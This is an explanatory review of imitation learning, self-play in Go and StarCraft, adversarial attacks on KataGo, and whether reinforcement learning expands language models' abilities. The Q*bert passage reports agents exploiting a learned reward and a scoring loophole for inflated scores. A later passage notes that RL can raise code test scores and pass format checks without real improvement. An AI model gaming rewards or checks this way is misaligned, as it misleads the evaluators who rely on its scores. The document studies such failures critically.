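*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a method that removes the need for people to rank demonstrations. D-REX trains an imitator, then replaces a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting attempts on the assumption that more randomness makes them worse, and learns from that ranking. D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On one of them, which used a simulated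 running robot, the only demonstration scored 188 and D-REX scored 973. Both papers report the best of three training runs, so a typical run probably did worse.

The D-REX paper also proves that a student will beat its demonstrators if

headroom > shortfall + 2e/(1 − γ).

The shortfall measures how far the student's behaviour is from the best possible, and e is the largest error in the learned reward for any one situation. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. If γ is 0.99 and e is 0.01, the last term is 2. Demonstrators 10 points below the best possible total then leave plenty of room for a shortfall, but if they are only 1 point below it, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will beat them, however well the RL works. Success with weak demonstrators is therefore poor evidence that the same method would beat strong ones.

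### When the inferred goal is wrong

Different rewards can explain the same ranking of demonstrations. Suppose a delivery robot's three attempts, from worst to best, deliver 1, 2 and 3 parcels and cover 2, 4 and 6 kilometres. A reward for parcels explains this ranking, but so does a reward for distance. A student trained on the distance reward would drive all day and might deliver nothing. Adding a fourth attempt that covers 8 kilometres but delivers no parcels, and ranking it last, would rule out the distance reward. Bad demonstrations can therefore be useful if they are labelled as bad.

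T-REX's learned reward had a similar flaw in Pong, where it favoured long games that neither side clearly won, but the student still did slightly better than the best demonstration. In Hero, where the learned reward also matched the real score poorly, the student scored zero. D-REX averaged −9.5 in Pong, worse than its demonstrators' average of 3.7.

A wrong goal can also produce a high score by accident. In Q\*bert, T-REX's reward matched the real score poorly, but the student found a repeatable trick absent from the demonstrations and scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. D-REX exploited a known loophole in the same game that allows almost unlimited points. An evaluator who looked only at the scores might mistake these results for exceptional skill.

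*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that both methods learn a reward and then leave it fixed, which can cause trouble when the student reaches situations the demonstrations didn't cover. The student is likely to reach more of these as it improves. In five of the eight Atari games, T-REX's reward still tracked the real score on attempts that were much better than any demonstration, so extrapolation can work well beyond the demonstrated performance. But the student can't tell from a learned reward when it has extrapolated too far, whereas a program that learns by self-play gets the true result of every game.

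### A skilled teacher with a poor controller

Demonstrations can also be poor because of the equipment. In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to pick up a cube using demonstrations from people whose controller moved the arm along only one axis at a time, although the robot could move along all axes at once. Plain imitation reproduced the people's slow, single-axis movements and took about 100 seconds, while their new method took 11.

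The method ignores the demonstrators' actions and learns only how close each situation is to the goal. A situation k steps before the end of a demonstration gets a progress value of 0.95^k, and the student's reward for each step is the increase in progress. An earlier version of this idea gave a value of zero to every situation outside the demonstrations, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead fill in the missing values when the student leaves familiar situations and later returns to them. For example, the student might leave the demonstrated path 20 steps from the end and rejoin it 10 steps from the end, after 5 steps of its own. The progress value then rises smoothly from 0.36 to 0.60 over those 5 steps, so the student earns the same reward in half as many steps as the demonstration took.

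In a simple grid test, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically and needed 32 moves. The student could also move diagonally, which made a 24-move route possible. The student averaged 25.2 moves, while every other method averaged more than 32.

Li and colleagues also varied the demonstrator's handicap in a simulated object-pushing task. Tighter limits on the demonstrator's movements made plain imitation much slower, but the new method did well under both mild and severe limits. Its final performance seems to have depended more on what the robot could do than on how fast the demonstrator was. Its lead over imitation mostly reflects the size of the handicap, and the grid test left almost no room for improvement. The method also needs a task with a clear end point, so it wouldn't help a robot that has to keep a room tidy.

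### When mixed data beat expert data

Expert demonstrations are generally better for a student that only imitates, because it copies bad attempts along with good ones. Demonstrations of mixed quality become more useful when the student has scores or rankings, and when the experts' attempts cover too little of the task.

In the maze, a single expert who takes the five-step route is a better teacher than A and B together. But if the test starts the student in a corridor the expert never used, the expert's record doesn't show how to get out, while the scored records of several mediocre walkers might. In robotics, Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem similarly implies that a clever learning method, including offline RL, can't make up for expert data that are too narrow.

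Direct comparisons give less clear evidence about the effect of demonstration quality. In the Atari tests, another imitation method got ten demonstrations from the agent's best recorded stage, while T-REX got a mixture of good and bad ones. The other method never outscored T-REX, but the two differ in so many ways that the data may not be the reason. Better demonstrations also didn't reliably increase T-REX's lead over them. T-REX beat the demonstrations at all three quality levels on two simulated robots, but on a third it fell below the best demonstration when the set included better ones.

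The demonstrators' skill alone is therefore a poor guide to how good a student will become. A forecaster also needs to know which situations the data cover and whether the student can tell good attempts from bad ones.

### Demonstrations that pass the same check

Developers often keep only the demonstrations that pass an automatic check, which is a simple kind of score. Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning What vs. Learning How* that demonstrations passing the same check can help or harm a student, depending on who produced them.

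The students were language models with 4 billion parameters that worked on medical records through different software interfaces. All of them learned from solved tasks on two interfaces. Some also learned from practice demonstrations on a third, with instructions that spelled out each step. Either a 4-billion-parameter model or a 32-billion-parameter model produced these demonstrations from the same 107 sets of instructions.

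| Source of the practice demonstrations | Success on the practised interface | Success on one of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 63.5% |
| 4-billion-parameter model | 34.4% | 52.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter model | 21.7% | 70.2% |

The smaller model's demonstrations were much messier, with a median of 17 turns and a maximum of 287, compared with 4 and 6 for the larger model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the process affects how well a student does on other interfaces, even when the check can't detect the difference.

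The margins of error are about ±10 points, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. On the practised interface, the weaker demonstrator's apparent advantage shrank to about 3 points in another comparison, but its messy demonstrations were still at least as useful as the tidy ones, perhaps because they showed more errors and recoveries.

Some demonstrations that failed the check were also useful. On a set of reasoning puzzles, failed demonstrations provided about 80% of the benefit of successful ones, because most used the interface correctly and differed mainly in the final answer. On the medical tasks, they provided only 8%, because most were long, broken sessions.

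## What game-playing systems show about human data and the final level of play

A program that plays against itself can try a move nobody has made and see who wins, whereas one that learns only from recorded games can't find out what would have happened. Games are therefore a good way to test whether human demonstrations affect how good a system eventually becomes or only how quickly it gets there.

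The best-known examples are DeepMind's Go programs. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. It had first learned by imitating human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, became superhuman at chess and shogi as well as Go.

### How AlphaGo Zero improves on its own moves

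AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a prediction of the result between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). It starts with random weights, so its first games are nonsense. Silver and colleagues then repeat four steps:

1. Before each move, the program searches ahead by running 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network suggests which moves to try and evaluates the positions they lead to.
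2. The program favours the moves that the search tried most often. It plays on until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its predictions closer to the actual results.
4. The updated network plays 400 games against the current best one. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

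At each point in a simulation, the search tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average result predicted so far for the move, and P is the probability the network assigns to it. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that included the move, and c controls how much the search explores.

Suppose c is 1, and the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%. After 100 simulations, 90 have tried A, with an average result of 0, and 10 have tried B, with an average of 0.3. A scores 0 + 0.8 × 10/91 = 0.09 and B scores 0.3 + 0.2 × 10/11 = 0.48, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing better, it might end up with 1,280 of the 1,600 simulations. Training then moves the network's probability for B from 20% towards 80%. In a similar position later, the search favours B from the start and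 can use its simulations to explore the moves that follow it.

AlphaGo Zero's search gives the network a target better than its current play, and once the network has caught up, a new search can produce a better target still. Averaging can't be repeated in this way, because a second imitator would only reproduce the first one's moves. The new information in each search comes from the rules, which determine what position follows each move and who has won at the end. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe each round as a small improvement that also raises the quality of the next round's games.

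Search remains important after training. The trained network has an Elo rating of 3,055 if it plays its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 if it searches for five seconds first.

The loop stops improving the network when the search no longer finds better moves than the network would choose on its own. This happens if the network plays perfectly, but it can also happen if the network is confidently wrong about some kind of position. The search relies on the network's evaluations, so more simulations may not correct the mistake.

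### What human games contributed in Go

Silver and colleagues rated four versions of the program on the same scale:

| Program | Elo rating | Human games in training | Other differences from AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 | yes | older networks and search, handcrafted inputs |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | yes | older networks and search, handcrafted inputs |
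| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | yes | handcrafted inputs, fast simulated games during search |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | no | |

None of these gaps isolates the effect of human games. AlphaGo Lee is 1,446 Elo points behind AlphaGo Zero, but most of that may come from its older networks. In a controlled comparison, Silver and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Switching to a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added about 600 more. These gains may not carry over exactly to the finished programs, but they leave much less of the gap to attribute to human data.

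AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison for AlphaGo Zero. It used the same network design, RL method and basic search, but it began by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11, close to the 87% score expected from their 327-point rating gap. The human games may have held Master back, but so may its handcrafted inputs, and Silver and colleagues don't report how long it trained. Master still became much stronger than human players after starting from their games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online and is rated 1,119 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol.

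Skill at predicting human moves is a poor guide to playing strength. In the best-controlled comparison between human games and self-play, Silver and colleagues trained two networks of the same design, one to predict moves in amateur games from an online Go server and the other by self-play. The network trained on human games correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0% after three days of training. But the self-taught network became the stronger player in less than 24 hours of training.

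This experiment changed both the data and the training method. It shows that self-play with RL can beat imitation, but not whether training on human games before self-play changes the final level of play. To find out, researchers would have to train the same program by self-play twice, starting once from random play and once from a human imitator, until both stopped improving. Silver and colleagues report no such experiment.

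Backgammon provides an earlier example of self-play overtaking imitation. In the late 1980s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built Neurogammon, a program that learned from an expert's choice of moves. His next program, TD-Gammon, learned by playing against itself. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) presents it as an early example of open-ended learning. With only a plain description of the board, TD-Gammon played about as well as Neurogammon. After Tesauro added Neurogammon's handcrafted features, it became clearly stronger than Neurogammon and approached the level of the best human players. The second version is the fairer comparison because both programs had those features. Backgammon also suits self-play unusually well, since the dice lead even a bad player into many different positions.

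### Why StarCraft needed human data

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned the game first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

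AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. Vinyals and colleagues then trained it further on 16,000 winning games at ratings above 6,200. They tested it anonymously on the game's official server:

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Players in the main set of recorded games | above 3,500 |
| AlphaStar after imitation | 3,699 on average, above 84% of players |
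| AlphaStar after RL | 5,835 to 6,275, above 99.8% of players |
| Players in the extra training games | above 6,200 |
| Dario Wünsch, a professional on the project | 6,336 |

The StarCraft imitator barely exceeded the minimum rating of its teachers and was far below the best of them. It did not gain a lead like the one the first ChessFormer gained by averaging. One likely reason is that a StarCraft game takes thousands of actions, so small errors have more time to build up.

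AlphaStar's final ratings are also less impressive next to its best teachers than next to the average player. The final system has three versions, one for each playable race. Only one is rated above 6,200, the minimum for the players in the extra training games, and all three are rated below Wünsch. RL took AlphaStar far beyond most of its teachers, but these ratings don't show that it passed the best ones.

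Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of human data by removing it from a simplified version of the system. This version used one map and one race, and each agent trained for at most 10 billion steps.

| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| RL without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices | 1,400 |
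| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

On this scale, an agent that does nothing is rated 0 and the game's own "very easy" computer opponent is rated 418, so the agent without human data was worse than an opponent meant for beginners.

The middle rows show that starting AlphaStar's RL from the imitator added only 84 points to imitation alone, while the penalty and the strategy rewards added another 520. Human data helped most when they kept influencing what the agent tried during RL.

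DeepMind writes that without prior knowledge, the system would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies. This is because the agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and must take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will play worse until it also learns to use them well, so reinforcement learning discourages it from continuing.

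Suppose a strategy works only if a player makes ten particular choices in a row. An agent that makes each choice 1% of the time will complete the sequence once in 10²⁰ attempts. An agent trained to imitate people who have done it, and that makes each choice half the time, will complete it about once in 1,000 attempts. The human examples don't have to be excellent, as long as they make success common enough for RL to reinforce it. In Go, by contrast, even two players who move at random finish the game and produce a winner, and search can find improvements a few moves ahead.

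The ablation shows only what happened within a fixed amount of training. In a much longer run, an agent without human data might find better strategies and rise above 149. Vinyals and colleagues also didn't test whether demonstrations from better players would have raised AlphaStar's final level. The penalty for departing from human play helped in these runs, but it might hinder a system that had become much better than people.

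In self-play, an agent can also keep beating its latest opponent without getting better overall. DeepMind compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. AlphaStar therefore trained against a league of almost 900 current and past agents, including "exploiters" trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. In the simplified setup, adding two kinds of exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Human games had made the basic strategies available, but much of the variety AlphaStar needed came from other agents.

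### Weak points in superhuman Go programs

Self-play doesn't cover a game in the same order as human teaching. Go beginners learn early about the "ladder", a sequence of captures that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. Other gaps can remain even after a program becomes far stronger than any person.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which also learns by self-play. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the attacker first lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the attacker surrounds from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but treats it as safe until it is too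 late.

The researchers found this "cyclic" attack by training a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program won 97% of its games against a 2022 version. If those games alone determined the ratings, it would be about 600 Elo points stronger than KataGo, even though its strategy is poor by ordinary standards. More search didn't remove the weakness, and the attack could succeed even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, also learned to use the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

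Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its self-play games from positions based on the attack. The updated program stopped losing to the original attacker. However, a retrained attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. About 64 are enough for superhuman play.
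- Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat every earlier attacker, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computation as KataGo, won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move.
- They also trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. The cyclic attack beat that too.

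The third result suggests that network design isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never learn about situations that neither side creates. People can easily see the danger in each new version of the attack, but training KataGo on one version gave it little protection against the next.

This is also a warning about league training, because AlphaStar's exploiters play much the same role as the attackers in Tseng and colleagues' second defence, which gave only partial protection. Vinyals and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's anonymous online games didn't measure how well it would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

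No later test of these attacks seems to have appeared, so it is unclear how vulnerable KataGo's 2025 and 2026 versions are. In July 2026, the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one under terms that favored him. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, Shin began with a two-stone advantage worth about 17 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

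In the second game, Shin simplified the position early and protected the initial lead to win by 4.5 points. In the deciding game, Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and won by 11.5, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report. KataGo gained ground in both of the games it lost. The match shows that KataGo's advantage over the best human is limited under these conditions. However, the reports describe careful, ordinary play, with no sign of a cyclic attack.

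An evaluator who wants to know whether a system has surpassed people therefore needs to test it against both ordinary opponents, to measure its usual strength, and opponents who try to exploit it, to find its weak points. Those weak points can remain even as its rating rises.

### Which features of games carry over

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but people still supplied the exact rules, the scoring method and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. The rules let the program calculate what follows from a move without testing it in the real world. A program that writes formal proofs has the same advantage, because a proof checker shows exactly what remains to be proved after each step. A doctor choosing a treatment has only an approximate model of how the patient will respond, so a long search using that model may favour treatments that look good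 only because the model is wrong.

Game-playing systems can also make a very large number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three-day run and 29 million in a later 40-day run. AlphaStar trained 12 agents at a time, each with 16,000 matches running at once. Better methods can reduce the computation needed. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, a post from the trading firm where KataGo's developer worked, KataGo matched a strong earlier program in 19 days on up to 28 graphics processors, with about one-fiftieth of that program's computation. Computer programs and formal proofs are also easy to test in large numbers, but new drugs are not.

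Winning is also the whole goal of a game, so a Go program that wins has succeeded, however strange its moves were. A computer program that passes all its tests may still be insecure or fail to do what its user wanted, so RL can raise test scores without producing better programs. Formal proofs are closer to games in this respect, if the theorem is stated correctly.

Silver and Hassabis suggested applying similar methods to protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. These problems have measurable results, as Go does, but the results can be harder to obtain. A laboratory can measure whether a new material conducts electricity, for example, but it first has to make the material, and simulations of its behaviour may be inaccurate. These problems also lack the equally matched opponent that self-play provides in Go.

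Finally, AlphaStar shows that a clear result isn't enough to train a system that almost never succeeds at first. Vinyals and colleagues note that their use of imitation works only where people can supply many demonstrations. Similarly, a language model that chose its words at random would almost never write a correct proof, but training on human text gives it enough successes to start learning from them.

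## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or brings out existing ones

Reinforcement learning (RL) with a verifiable reward can raise a language model's scores a lot. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, what the base model could already do limits the gain.

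### Comparing one attempt with many

Researchers try to tell whether RL adds abilities or brings out existing ones by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. They compare the models' pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Suppose the base model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, so its pass@256 is 92%. If RL raises the success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 59 points, but pass@256 rises by only 8, to 100%. If the base model's success rate had been zero, pass@1 would have risen by 60 points and pass@256 by 100. A large gain in pass@1 may therefore only mean that rare successes have become common.

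In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They compared each base model with a version that other researchers had trained by RL. The six test sets ranged from primary-school word problems to the AIME 2024 competition, and the models had up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

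The trained models were ahead on single attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Programming and image questions showed the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

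Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easiest to guess, then read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. In five of six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one sound solution. Guessing also can't easily explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

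In a further experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became more reliable, but the share of problems it could solve at all shrank. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results after a comparable amount of training. Making the trained models' answers more random recovered only part of the loss. After training, pass@1 (the share of problems solved in a single attempt) was still far below the base model's pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts). RL could therefore in principle more than double the single-attempt score without making any new problem solvable.

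Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current RL methods don't. But DeepSeek-R1 was trained with large-scale RL, so some of what the smaller model learned may have come from RL on the larger one.

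Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made a closer comparison by training the same base model on the same problems, once with RL and once by imitation. On Minerva, the RL model scored 41% on single attempts, and the imitation model scored 36%. With 256 attempts, the imitation model scored 67% and the RL model 55%.

### Whether RL can reward what a model never does

RL learns from the model's own attempts, which suggests a theoretical reason for these results. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Each attempt then influences training in proportion to

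(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from it. Rare successes don't help much either, because if the model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, only 8% of groups of eight attempts will include both successes and failures.

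A more formal argument starts from the goal that Wu and colleagues set out, which rewards correct answers but penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The model that best meets this goal has

odds of success = e^β × the base model's odds of success,

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Odds of zero therefore stay at zero.

Wu and colleagues accept that the odds of a correct solution are never exactly zero in practice, because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability. So they count a problem as within a model's reach if the model solves it within a stated number of attempts. Their argument is therefore about how many attempts a solution takes. A solution that appears once in a billion attempts is possible in principle, but ordinary RL will almost never find it.

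However, RL may be able to teach a model the steps of a hard problem through easier ones. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so 1,024 attempts have only about a 1% chance of including a success. But it solves easier problems that need just two of those steps once in 100 attempts, and RL can learn from those successes. If this raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model will solve the five-step problem about 33% of the time, even if it never solved one during training.

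### Longer training

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues introduced ProRL, a method for continuing RL much longer than usual. It penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy, but periodically replaces that copy with a newer one. They argued that ProRL expands the range of problems a model can solve, particularly puzzles that the base model does badly on.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared the second version of the ProRL model with its base model on individual questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each question. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388. Luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so the difference probably reflects a real narrowing of the range of questions the model can solve.

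The effect varied from puzzle to puzzle. One hard task was to colour a network so that no two linked points match. The first ProRL model solved 96% of these problems on single attempts and the base model 12%, but both solved 100% when given 2,048 attempts. On a task that involved counting legs, the ProRL model solved 28% on single attempts and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved 30% and the base model 40%. On three other puzzle tasks, the ProRL model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.

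*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar mixture of gains and losses within single training runs. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training continued, it lost the ability to solve more and more of the problems that the base model had solved at least once. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests, which suggests that the choice of training problems partly causes the losses.

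### Tasks the base model never solved

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) created tasks that no model could have seen in pretraining. They adapted a game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries, and invented a programming language for describing the factories. In one family of puzzles, the factory must recognise tapes that contain a given sequence of colours.

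A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each (pass@128). Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. Ordinary RL made no progress because there were no successes to reward.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely, but those few successes were enough for further training to build on. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and little changed for about 450 steps. Then the success rate rose suddenly, and the model went on to solve the whole family of puzzles.

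Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family, the model passed a few more tests but never solved a whole puzzle. Training first on a different family helped when that family also involved recognising patterns, but not when it involved comparing numbers.

In a separate experiment, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, compared with almost none before reinforcement learning. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution.

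These results show that RL can take a model from almost certain failure to reliable success, but not how the model's methods change. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could follow these changes step by step because they designed both the task and the pretraining data. They trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". During RL, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter using at most 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying the rules one at a time takes too many tokens.

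On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps. For example, the two rules above turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a", so the model could replace "bae" with "a" directly. The pretraining data contained only single steps. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of RL and were more common than single steps by about round 12,500.

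Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The copy improved faster at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happens to do no harm, and a model trained by imitation learns that step too. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes.

Merged steps became common only if the pretraining data had often shown several simplifying steps in a row. Having the same proportion of simplifying steps scattered among other moves was not enough.

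The method also worked with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that simplified logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time within the token limit, using at most 16 attempts each. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. However, it solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within the limit, so it could probably have solved many of the longer ones with more tokens. RL gave the model a more efficient method, which is a weaker result than teaching it to solve problems it couldn't have solved with any number of tokens.

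### Search tools and a few worked solutions

Some questions require an agent to use one search result to decide what to look up next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first identify the director. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool on 200 questions and tested it on 100 new questions of this kind. On single attempts, the base model led by 36% to 34%. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent led by 81% to 77%, the reverse of Yue and colleagues' pattern. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, both models solved 84 out of 100.

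The RL agent's lead over the base model at k = 64 depends on only six questions. The agent solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. The evidence for a lead over imitation is stronger. The RL agent solved nine questions that an agent trained on expert searches missed, and missed one that the other agent solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only 2% of the time.

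Zhai and colleagues think RL made the agent use its existing strategies in better proportions, especially when reasoning about what it had found. That can raise pass@64 as well as pass@1, so a lead that grows with k doesn't prove that the agent learned a new strategy. For example, if the success rate on a question rises from 0.5% to 5%, pass@64 rises from 27% to 96%.

Cai and colleagues combined RL with a small amount of teaching. They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds, each with three steps:

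1. The model makes 256 attempts at each training problem, to find out which ones it can barely solve or can't solve.
2. It learns to imitate between 20 and 43 solutions from a teacher model to problems near that limit.
3. It trains by RL on problems chosen to include both hard ones and ones it can sometimes solve.

On three mathematics tests, the new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the base model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts in 538 cases. After training with the new method, the models could solve the problem in 226 of those cases, and they failed in only 38 cases where the base model had succeeded. But Cai and colleagues compared the method only with the base models and ordinary RL, so it is unclear how much the teacher's solutions, the choice of problems and the RL each contributed.

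After each round, three of the models still couldn't solve some of the 1,948 training problems. For one model, the number of unsolved problems fell steadily from 88 to 71, 58 and 48. For another, it fell from 113 to 41 in the first round and then rose slightly to 43 and 45. The third also made most of its progress in the first round. Repeating the process may therefore keep improving some models but not others.

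### Problems already within reach

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, identified 29 primary-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right afterwards when it always chose its most probable next token. The base model had already solved each of the 29 at least once in 64 attempts, and got them right on about 24% of single attempts, so none of this improvement required a new ability. These problems were fairly easy for the base model, however, so the result doesn't show what RL can do with problems the base model almost never solves.

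Du and colleagues also studied a related model's internal features, which are patterns of activity linked to recognisable properties of the text. A short RL run mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. When grading required the correct format, RL raised accuracy from 5% to 17.5%, and artificially strengthening the same features in the base model raised it to 19%. Accuracy changed much less when the format didn't count. Part of an RL gain can therefore come from presenting answers in a form that the automatic check accepts.

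Training for another 2,000 steps did more, raising accuracy from 30% to 41% even when Du and colleagues ignored the format. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined arithmetic errors and found that RL changed what a model wrote but not how it represented those errors internally.

### Why the results differ

The effect of RL depends heavily on how well the base model already knows the task. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that RL tends to improve performance on problems a model already handles well. Training on hard problems does more to expand the range of problems it can solve, but long training on them can make it forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting can hide the gains in a subject the model knows well, but the model has little to forget in an unfamiliar one.

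One experiment applied reinforcement learning (RL) to a small image classifier whose pretraining data contained far more examples of some classes than of others. RL on the common classes reduced the share of images the classifier could get right at least once in several attempts. RL on the rare classes raised that share at first, but the share later fell as the classifier forgot the common classes.

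This fits most of the evidence. Yue and colleagues found that training narrowed the range of problems models could solve in mathematics and programming, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as familiar subjects for these models. Most of ProRL's new successes were outside mathematics, and the game Sun and colleagues used was completely new to the model.

The effect of RL may also depend on whether the model has already seen solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32 if it started before the model had trained on worked solutions to the same questions. The paper proposes that a model that has already seen the solutions mostly refines them instead of looking for others. But 32 attempts are too few to rule out that RL only made rare successes more common.

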